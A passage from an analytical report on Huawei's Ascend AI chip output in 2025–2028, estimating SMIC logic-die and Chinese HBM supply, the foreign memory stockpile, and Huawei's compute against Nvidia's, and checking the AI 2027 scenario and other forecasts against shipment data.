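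Smaller designers may therefore struggle to get wafers even though Huawei has enough. If SMIC can make 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, logic dies shouldn't limit Ascend production in 2026. If it can make fewer than 20,000, phones and AI chips compete for wafers, but the government could give priority to AI chips. In both cases, high-bandwidth memory is probably the tighter limit for Huawei.

### The dies that TSMC made

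TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei in late 2020 because of US export controls. In 2024 Huawei got around them through an intermediary, Sophgo, which bought roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies in all. Each could go into a 910B, which has one die, or a 910C, which has two.

That was enough for almost everything Huawei shipped in the next two years. Patel and colleagues put its output at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 2025 chips contain:

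(653,000 × 2) + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies

The 2024 chips contain between 0.5 and 0.76 million dies, depending on how many of the chips were 910Cs. If a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei used between 2.5 and 2.8 million over the two years, slightly fewer than TSMC had made for it.

SMIC supplied some of these dies, so part of the TSMC stock lasted longer. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses it up during 2026. Ascend shipments through the end of 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can produce, and 2026 is the first year Huawei has had to rely on SMIC for most of its dies.

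TSMC may still be unknowingly helping Huawei. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei uses shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and its server processor, which uses a 5 nm process that SMIC cannot match. Each chip TSMC makes this way leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends.

### How many years SMIC is behind

One way to measure the gap is to ask when TSMC first mass-produced chips as dense as SMIC's:

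| SMIC process | Density (million transistors per mm²) | In production | Comparable TSMC process | In production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | | 2023 | 7 nm | 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | 113 | late 2025 | N6 | 2020 | 5 years |
| N+4 | about 138 | by 2028 | N5 | 2020 | 8 years |

The last row is a forecast that combines Ahmad and Wagner's estimate of the density SMIC could reach with Epoch AI's expectation that Huawei will use N+4 for the chip it plans to ship in late 2028. Ahmad and Wagner think each improvement needed for N+4 is plausible by itself, but that the combination makes N+4 harder than N+3 was. They estimate a density of 164 million transistors per square millimetre for N+5, the next process, which might arrive around 2030. TSMC's N3E process already reached about 216 million in 2023.

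By this measure, AI 2027's "three years" understates China's lag. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, puts Chinese logic manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC. The dates above support the upper end of that range for now and a longer gap by 2028.

The gap between SMIC and TSMC is steadier when measured by transistor density alone. Nvidia's Rubin uses a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep about the same lead until 2030, as it introduces its 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and its 1.4 nm-class process by 2029. Even at a constant ratio, the gap in years can grow, because density now improves more slowly than it used to and a factor of two takes longer to make up.

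Newer processes use less power as well as being denser. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's small, efficient processor cores is 20% faster than Huawei's best phone core and draws 1 watt, while Huawei's draws 4.5. Apple's better design accounts for some of that gap, but its chips also use newer TSMC processes.

Huawei hopes to get around the limit by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to make 1.4-nanometre chips this way by 2031 without EUV. TSMC plans to mass-produce such chips in 2028, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

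The comparison makes Huawei look better than it should, because Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner convert its 2031 target to 295 million transistors per square millimetre. AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI chip made by TSMC, has 460 million in 2026 when counted the same way. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, so it doesn't affect Dean's forecast of a 12% share, which only runs to the end of 2027.

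### China's own lithography machines

China could escape the density limit if it built its own EUV scanners. It finished a prototype in early 2025, using some parts from older ASML machines, according to Reuters reporting summarised by TrendForce (2025). The prototype generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by December 2025. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. CEIAS believes the Chinese prototypes are most likely far from reliable or fully functional.

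A prototype that prints a few working chips would still be far from a machine that prints thousands of wafers a month at a good yield. Even if China met the 2028 target, the machine would come too late to affect Dean's compute forecast, which stops at the end of 2027. Epoch AI doubts that any of China's efforts to build advanced lithography machines will succeed before 2030.

Immersion scanners are an easier goal, and some forecasters expect China to make its own by 2030. @lithos_graphein rejects these forecasts on commercial grounds, saying that Nikon already makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced factories. On this account, a newcomer with a worse machine would have even less chance while Chinese factories can use ASML's. @lithos_graphein therefore opposes the MATCH Act, arguing that it would leave Chinese engineers with hundreds of ASML scanners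 to take apart and operating data that would show them how to build their own.

The Chinese government can order factories to use domestic equipment even when it is worse, so the argument about customers is less persuasive for China than for an ordinary market. It is unclear how quickly engineers could turn a dismantled scanner into a production line for new ones. For the next few years, SMIC's output depends mostly on the ASML machines it already has and whether it can keep them running.

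## High-bandwidth memory

Huawei can get more logic dies than it can use, because it doesn't have enough memory to go with them. In 2024 and 2025 it relied on foreign HBM that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. That stock will probably run out in 2026, when China's own manufacturers are only beginning to produce HBM. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use slower memory instead.

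### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM is a stack of eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, on top of a base die. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a SemiAnalysis study, describe how manufacturers build it:

1. They etch narrow holes into a DRAM wafer and fill them with metal. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and data between the layers.
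2. They glue the wafer to a carrier, grind it thin enough to expose the vias, and add tiny solder bumps to both sides.
3. They cut up the wafer and bond the dies on top of one another, aligned to within a few thousandths of a millimetre.

The vias take up space. SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4 memory, so HBM needs nearly twice as much silicon for the same amount of data.

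Stacking is hard because one bad bond can ruin all the dies in the stack. If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of eight-layer stacks work (0.99 to the power of 8) and 89% of twelve-layer stacks. If only 95% succeed, the figures fall to 66% and 54%. Thin dies also crack and warp, small alignment errors add up from layer to layer, and heat builds up inside the stack.

Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, which Huawei can't add after packaging the chip. With eight million stacks, Huawei could make at most a million 910Cs, even if it had logic dies for five million.

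Patel and colleagues estimated in their 2025 study of Ascend production that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year with enough HBM, instead of 805,000. For 2026, they estimated that it could make more than 5 million 910Cs with enough HBM, instead of 300,000. The 5 million is probably too high, since SMIC's output seems to have fallen short of their projections. But the Chinese government apparently agreed that HBM was the bottleneck. In trade talks with Washington, it asked for looser controls on HBM, and not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

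### The foreign stockpile

BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Most of Samsung's stacks were HBM2E, which is two generations older than the HBM3E in Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

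Epoch AI describes the stockpile as more than 10 million stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascends. The number of chips depends on the model, because a 910B needs only half as much memory as a 910C. To work out how much was left at the start of 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that a fifth of its chips failed in packaging and took their memory with them:

| | Stacks |
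|---|---|
| Huawei's share (13 million × 0.8) | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs (4 stacks each, plus losses) | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs (8 stacks each, plus losses) | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs. This result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile. At 70%, Huawei would have had enough left for 150,000 chips, and at 90%, enough for 410,000. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign HBM to run out even earlier, by the end of 2025.

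AI 2027 expected Huawei to add two million 910Cs in the year to mid-2026. Those chips would need 16 million HBM stacks, or 20 million with packaging losses, which is more than China had ever stockpiled. If the forecast counted dies, and so meant one million chips, Huawei would still have needed about 10 million stacks that year. Dean treats HBM as a bottleneck only for the world as a whole. A similar estimate for China would have shown that Huawei could not make two million 910Cs in that time.

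Some foreign HBM still gets into China. The controls cover loose stacks but allow HBM already attached to a chip slow enough to export. Two suppliers, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, allegedly used this exception to send China non-functional chips, from which the buyers could unsolder the memory. Patel and colleagues believed this particular trade had stopped by September 2025. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3 in June 2026, partly through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries.

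### CXMT's plans

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but it has used very little of its capacity for HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate its wafer starts per month at the end of each year, and Epoch AI estimates how much of the resulting HBM will go to Huawei:

| End of year | All DRAM | HBM | HBM as a share of DRAM | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | |
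| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own AI chips.

CXMT has a commercial reason to hold back from making HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM more profitable. CXMT's stock-market prospectus sets out about $4.1 billion of spending and does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, so their forecast depends on government pressure as well as engineering.

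Export controls make it harder for China to convert DRAM lines to HBM. The conversion mainly requires machines for making through-silicon vias (TSVs). The US restricts sales of American machines that etch the holes, and export controls also cover the machines that fill them. But CXMT can still buy etching machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron, and it stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024. Most machines for cutting and bonding dies are not controlled.

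Low yields are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work and that 70% of its eight-layer stacks survive assembly:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

So only a quarter of the dies end up in a working stack. If bonding causes all the assembly losses, about 95.6% of bonds succeed. At that rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

Other Chinese companies make little HBM. XMC, a manufacturer in Wuhan that works with Huawei, was making HBM only on a research scale in August 2025. Epoch AI assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it. JHICC makes small quantities of the older HBM2E, mainly for testing and niche products, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026).

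### What CXMT had shipped by late 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported in January 2026 that CXMT was on track to produce HBM3 by the end of the year. But TrendForce reported the same month that technical barriers and pressure to use Chinese equipment were delaying mass production. By June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce a steady supply of eight-layer HBM3 and might skip to the next generation, HBM3E.

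CXMT seems to have done that. It had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by August, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. By the end of October it had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Its yield was 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4.

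*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping chips with what it called its own HBM but did not say who made it. The HBM version of the Ascend 950 had certainly reached customers by then, since the first data centre to use it opened in mid-November at a cost of 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 a chip, that budget would buy at most 7,500 chips. The data centre therefore proves that Huawei has some suitable HBM, but gives little indication of how much it has or whether CXMT made it.

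Chip prices also point to a shortage. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised their prices by 20 to 50% in 2026 as memory became more expensive, Reuters reports. HBM from unofficial sources can cost several times the normal price.

### Two million stacks or seven million?

Estimates of how much HBM China will make in 2026 differ more than threefold. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2023 smuggling forecast, expects China to make about 7 million, enough for about 590,000.

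A rough calculation shows how the same factory could produce either number. At SK Hynix's density, a 16-gigabit HBM die measures about 100 square millimetres, and about 640 fit on a wafer. If a quarter of them end up in working eight-layer stacks, each wafer provides about 20 stacks. The total then depends on how many wafers CXMT processes:

30,000 a month × 12 × 20 ≈ 7.2 million stacks

8,300 a month × 12 × 20 ≈ 2.0 million stacks

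The higher estimate matches a factory running at its forecast year-end capacity for all of 2026, but CXMT started the year at only 5,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI also assumes that a new wafer takes about five months to become a finished AI chip, so wafers started after July don't become chips until 2027. If capacity rises steadily through 2026, CXMT starts about 110,000 wafers early enough to become chips that year, enough for 2.2 million stacks. Epoch AI says that allowing for the gradual increase and the delay cuts its own estimate of Huawei's output from domestic HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

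A much higher yield could also produce a figure near 7 million stacks. At SK Hynix's 70% yield, the same 110,000 wafers would provide about 6 million. A yield that high is very unlikely in 2026, given that Reuters reported 20 to 30%.

The estimates also differ in how many stacks end up in Huawei's chips. Grunewald's estimate of 590,000 chips uses 4.7 million of the 7 million stacks. The remaining third is presumably for packaging losses and other designers. Patel and colleagues divide their 2 million stacks by roughly eight per chip, which implicitly assumes that Huawei gets every stack and wastes none. If a third of their stacks were also set aside, the rest would be enough for only about 170,000 910Cs.

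Epoch AI's estimate is closer to the lower one. It expects domestic HBM to supply 240,000 Ascend 950s with four stacks each. With a fifth of the stacks lost in packaging, Huawei would need 1.2 million, which implies total Chinese production of about 1.6 million. Because each stack holds 24 gigabytes instead of 16, these would hold slightly more memory in total than Patel and colleagues' 2 million. The other designers, who get a quarter of CXMT's output, would then receive about 350,000 stacks, less than one for each of the 500,000 chips that Cambricon alone wants to make.

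The reports from late 2026 support the lower estimates, and even those may be too high. A company that had not started regular production of HBM3E by the end of October is unlikely to have supplied more than a million stacks in time for chips finished that year, unless it made a lot of unreported HBM3.

### Why Huawei split the Ascend 950

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second, and a cheaper 950DT has 96 gigabytes at the same speed.

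Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. The chip's memory bandwidth is half that of the older 910C. In a photograph that apparently shows the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. In early 2026, when the 950PR went into mass production, CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities but had very little HBM.

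The two versions suit different stages of running a language model. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes all of the user's prompt at once. It reads the model's weights from memory and uses them for every token, so arithmetic takes most of the time. In the second stage, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and memory speed matters most, as in the comparison of the H20 and the H100. With the same model of 70 billion one-byte weights and a single user, the rated speeds give:

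| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | 0.28 seconds | 0.28 seconds |
| Decode, each new token | 44 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |

The slower memory doesn't affect prefill speed here, but decode takes two and a half times as long. A data centre can process prompts on 950PRs and generate answers on 950DTs, so Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the work that needs it most.

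### Huawei's 2026 chips by source of memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 50% |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 29% |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 16% |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% |

The figure for the 950PR comes from a report of Huawei's plans. Of the 430,000 910Cs, 280,000 come from the remaining stockpile. The other 150,000 exist because Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 and saved some of its stock. Huawei can't put the old stacks in the 950DT, which needs faster memory and 24 gigabytes in each stack.

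Two-thirds of the chips can use Chinese memory, but about two-thirds of those with HBM depend on foreign stacks. Most of the chips that depend on foreign stacks are 910Cs, which Huawei can't keep making in such numbers once the stockpile is gone.

The 80,000 chips with smuggled HBM are the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, assumed the extra money came from smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte, and attributed 80% of the result to Huawei. If smugglers charged three times as much, the same revenue would cover memory for only about 27,000 chips. But the method misses any HBM that reached China through other companies.

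Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM now looks optimistic too, because CXMT seems to have produced so little. If CXMT and XMC supplied only half as much HBM as Epoch AI expected, Huawei would make 120,000 fewer 950DTs, or 8% fewer Ascends in total. The loss would matter more for decode, because the 950DT is Huawei's only new chip with fast memory.

Huawei does not seem to expect the shortage to end soon. In early December, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026), it asked prospective buyers of the Ascend 960DT, a version of its 2027 chip, to supply their own HBM. In February 2027, its researchers are due to present a conference paper on a custom form of HBM whose connection to the logic die is twice as wide as HBM4's. A wider connection can carry more data without faster memory dies, which would help with CXMT's weakness in speed. It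 would not improve the low yields, and a design at the conference-paper stage is still far from mass production.

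## Huawei's Ascend output against Nvidia's

AI 2027 projected that Huawei would add about 800,000 H100e to China's compute in the year to mid-2026, and Huawei probably came close. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia sells that year. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the rated speed. Huawei's newest chip also trails Nvidia's by more than the three years described in the scenario.

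### Multiplying chips by performance

Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, and Nvidia's sales at 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips. For 2026 this gives:

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

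Multiplying the two gaps gives a factor of about 26 (3.9 × 6.6), which Epoch AI rounds to 25. At the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

Nvidia's average is high because most of its 2026 chips are B300s, the fastest Blackwells, or Rubins. Huawei's average depends on its mix of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 older 910Cs. Both versions of the 950 have a rating of 0.505 H100e, and Epoch AI's total then implies about 0.79 for the 910C:

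(750,000 + 320,000) × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.79 ≈ 880,000 H100e

AI 2027's figure of 0.4 H100e per 910C is about half that, which is further evidence that its two million chips were actually dies.

The older chip is also faster, because Huawei used less silicon in the 950. Huawei made about 580,000 H100e in 2025, based on the mix of chips that Patel and colleagues estimated for that year and counting each 910B as half a 910C. The number of chips it makes therefore almost doubles in 2026, but their total compute grows by only about 50%.

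Even 880,000 may be slightly too high. Huawei sells the 950PR on a card called the Atlas 350, which performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second instead of the planned 2,000 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. If all 750,000 of the 950PRs ran at that speed, Huawei's total would fall to about 800,000 H100e.

### Checking the estimate against shipments

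The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Ascends shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 in the second half.

That is a large increase, but Huawei managed a similar one the year before. It shipped about 812,000 chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*, or about 2.7 times its total for the first half. The same pattern in 2026 would give:

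572,000 × 2.7 ≈ 1.5 million

The annual total is less certain than the close match suggests, because a single year is a poor guide to seasonal patterns and Huawei may run short of memory in late 2026. Still, the first-half figure makes an annual total below a million unlikely.

AI 2027 forecast 800,000 H100e of Huawei compute for the year to mid-2026. Huawei shipped about 500,000 Ascends in the second half of 2025 and 572,000 in the next six months, or nearly 1.1 million in all. Together they provided between 650,000 and 800,000 H100e, depending on how many of the 2026 chips were 950PRs. The forecast was therefore about right, even though AI 2027 did not model where the logic dies and memory would come from.

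### One Ascend against one Nvidia chip

The gap between individual chips depends on the workload. The table uses Huawei's planned figures for the 950PR and 950DT. The B300's H100e rating is Dean's figure for the B200, which has about the same 8-bit speed.

| Chip | H100e | Trillion 4-bit operations a second | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | | 3.2 | |
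| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1.6 | $16,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 2,000 | 4.0 | $20,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | | 3.35 | |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | | 4.8 | $25,000–35,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 13,500 | 8.0 | $40,000 |

The B300 is about five times as fast as the 950DT with 8-bit numbers and almost seven times as fast with 4-bit numbers, which companies increasingly use to run models. Its memory is only twice as fast. The 950DT is therefore a much stronger competitor than you would expect from its H100e rating for work that depends on memory speed, such as generating text for a few users at a time. The 950PR is much weaker for that work. TrendForce reports that the version on sale also has slower memory than planned, at 1.4 terabytes a second.

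The gap is even smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, and the two chips provide equal memory speed per dollar.

The tie in memory speed per dollar may not have lasted. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a shortage of components. If the old price was $20,000, the new one is $32,000, and the B300 would also provide 1.6 times the 950DT's memory speed per dollar.

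But Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300 for use in China. A server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 there in late October, or roughly $112,000 per chip. A 950DT at $32,000 costs about $63,000 per H100e, a little over half as much as the H200, and provides almost three times as much memory bandwidth per dollar. So a Chinese company might reasonably buy Huawei's chips even though Nvidia's are better value everywhere else.

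### How many years behind?

Dean wrote that Chinese chips were "around 3 years behind Nvidia". This was a fair description of Huawei's 910C when it came out in early 2025. The chip was about 80% as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But the 910C relied on foreign dies and memory, so it is a poor measure of what China can make on its own.

The 950 relies much more on SMIC and is half as fast as the H100. It falls between the H100 and the A100 (about 0.32 H100e) in speed. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and if it had improved its chips steadily from the A100 to the H100, it would have reached the 950's speed in 2021. By this measure, Huawei's 2026 chip is about five years behind. Epoch AI puts the gap at four years because it compares the 950 directly with the H100.

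The 950DT's memory speed is between that of the H100 and that of the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. That makes it about three years behind, but Huawei had planned the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, after the date of the passage in AI 2027. "Three years" therefore understates Huawei's lag in arithmetic speed but is about right for the memory speed of its best chip at the end of 2026.

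Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* put the release of the first of these, the Ascend 960, in the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced earlier dates for both versions of the chip. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

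The change affects a widely used forecast. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations from December 2025, expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI gives 17.5 times for 2027. It gets this by comparing Rubin, which performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, with the 950:

35,000 ÷ 2,000 = 17.5

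The 960 is rated at 4,000 trillion, so if the 960DT ships on time, the gap will be about nine times instead, still wider than in 2026. The 960DT would roughly match the H100's arithmetic speed more than four years after the H100 came out.

Huawei would need the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, so its lag would stay at about four years. Most of the planned improvement has to come from putting more or larger dies in each package, because Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20%. Larger packages have more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory.

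### Output with Chinese HBM alone

Much of Huawei's 2026 output uses foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a stockpile that is running out. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM alone would be enough for only 240,000 950DTs in 2026, or about 120,000 H100e. Nvidia's output would be almost 200 times as large.

Epoch AI divides this gap into two parts. One is how much usable HBM each company has, after losses in manufacturing. The other is how much compute each company gets from a gigabyte of it. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia's total lead, and the same method works for memory speed:

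| Nvidia's lead, in multiples of Huawei's figure | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Total compute | 197 | 100 |
| Memory speed per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory speed | 70 | 32 |

The HBM gap narrows because China starts from almost nothing. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM would grow about twelvefold in two years as CXMT and XMC add production lines and waste less, while Nvidia's supply would nearly double. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's share of the world's HBM to fall from 52% to 44% as other companies buy more.

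The gap in compute per gigabyte widens for two reasons. Nvidia will be selling faster chips without giving each one more memory. Huawei is moving in the opposite direction, because the 960 is twice as fast as the 950 but has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026:

| H100e per 1,000 gigabytes of HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
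|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia | 14 | 32 |

About a third of the widening, measured in ratios, is therefore Huawei's own choice. That choice also means that launching the 960DT early would not increase Huawei's total compute while HBM is scarce. One 960 needs as much HBM as three 96-gigabyte 950DTs but is only twice as fast as one of them, so Huawei would end up with a third less compute from the same HBM. It could give each 960 less memory, as Nvidia may do with its 2028 chip, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC.

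The 2028 figures are especially uncertain because of Nvidia's plans. Reports of the memory in its Rubin Ultra chip range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. The chip could be no faster than Rubin or up to twice as fast.

Epoch AI's headline result is that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. This is not the same as 1% with only Chinese memory. The estimate leaves out the 950PR, which has slower memory that Chinese companies probably make. Counting those 750,000 chips for 2026 changes the result from about 0.5% to just over 2%:

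(750,000 + 240,000) × 0.505 ≈ 500,000 H100e

Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would use slower memory again before 2030. The 960PR might use it, since its name matches the 950PR's, but the name alone is weak evidence.

The gap is also smaller, though only somewhat, when measured by memory bandwidth and counting all of Huawei's 2026 chips, including those with foreign memory. At their planned speeds, the 1.5 million Ascends have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's chips have as much as about 21 million H100s, which makes its lead 18 times rather than 26.

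### Forecasts of Huawei's output

The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, and SemiAnalysis at one point expected 200,000 to 300,000. McGuire used 400,000 for a median case and 800,000 for a high case, which was meant to exceed what most analysts thought possible.

| Forecast | Year | Output | Later evidence |
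|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 chips | about 800,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2025 | 400,000 chips | about 800,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 chips | about 800,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million chips | 572,000 by June |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million chips | 572,000 by June |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 572,000 by June |
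| McGuire, median and high cases | 2027 | 2 to 4 million chips | |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | about 1 million H100e | |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case | 2030 | 12 to 18 million H100e | |

The Commerce Department's figure was about a quarter of the number of Ascends Huawei delivered. It seems more accurate as an estimate of what China could make by itself, because most of the 2025 chips contained foreign dies and memory. McGuire's high case was almost exactly right for 2025, but the 2026 total will probably fall between the high and low cases.

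McGuire's main conclusion holds up better than the median case. Even with two million chips in 2026, Huawei was projected to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and Epoch AI's estimate is slightly lower. Doubling the number of Ascends would matter a lot to China but still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 depends mostly on CXMT, which has started HBM production late and with poor yields. If CXMT is delayed by another year, even a million H100e would be optimistic. Smuggled HBM could raise the figure, but China would need a lot of it. Smuggling ten times China's own supply would cost more than $40 billion and bring Huawei to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

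Epoch AI deliberately chose generous assumptions for its 2030 estimate. It assumes that Chinese memory makers will process two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, though some analysts expect 1.4 million, and that 30% of them will be used for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei will keep doubling the speed of its chips and give each one 384 gigabytes of memory. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, which is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

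With 1.4 million wafers and everything else unchanged, the range would be roughly 8 to 13 million H100e. China could overtake the United States after 2030, as Dean thought possible, only if Huawei grew far faster than in the optimistic case or Nvidia's growth stalled.

### Other Chinese designers

Huawei made about half of the Chinese AI chips shipped in 2025. The next largest designer was T-Head, owned by the online retailer Alibaba. Kunlunxin, a subsidiary of the search company Baidu, and the independent Cambricon came next. The table's 2025 figures are from Tom's Hardware. Its 2026 figures, apart from Huawei's, are IDC's market shares multiplied by a total of about two million chips, which comes from Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China* (2026).

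| Designer | Chips in 2025 | Chips in the first half of 2026 | Market share in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | | 60,000 | 3% |

By June, Cambricon had shipped almost as many chips as in all of 2025, but it would need to ship another 400,000 in six months to reach its reported target of 500,000 for the year. That seems very unlikely while SMIC's capacity is tight and HBM is scarce.

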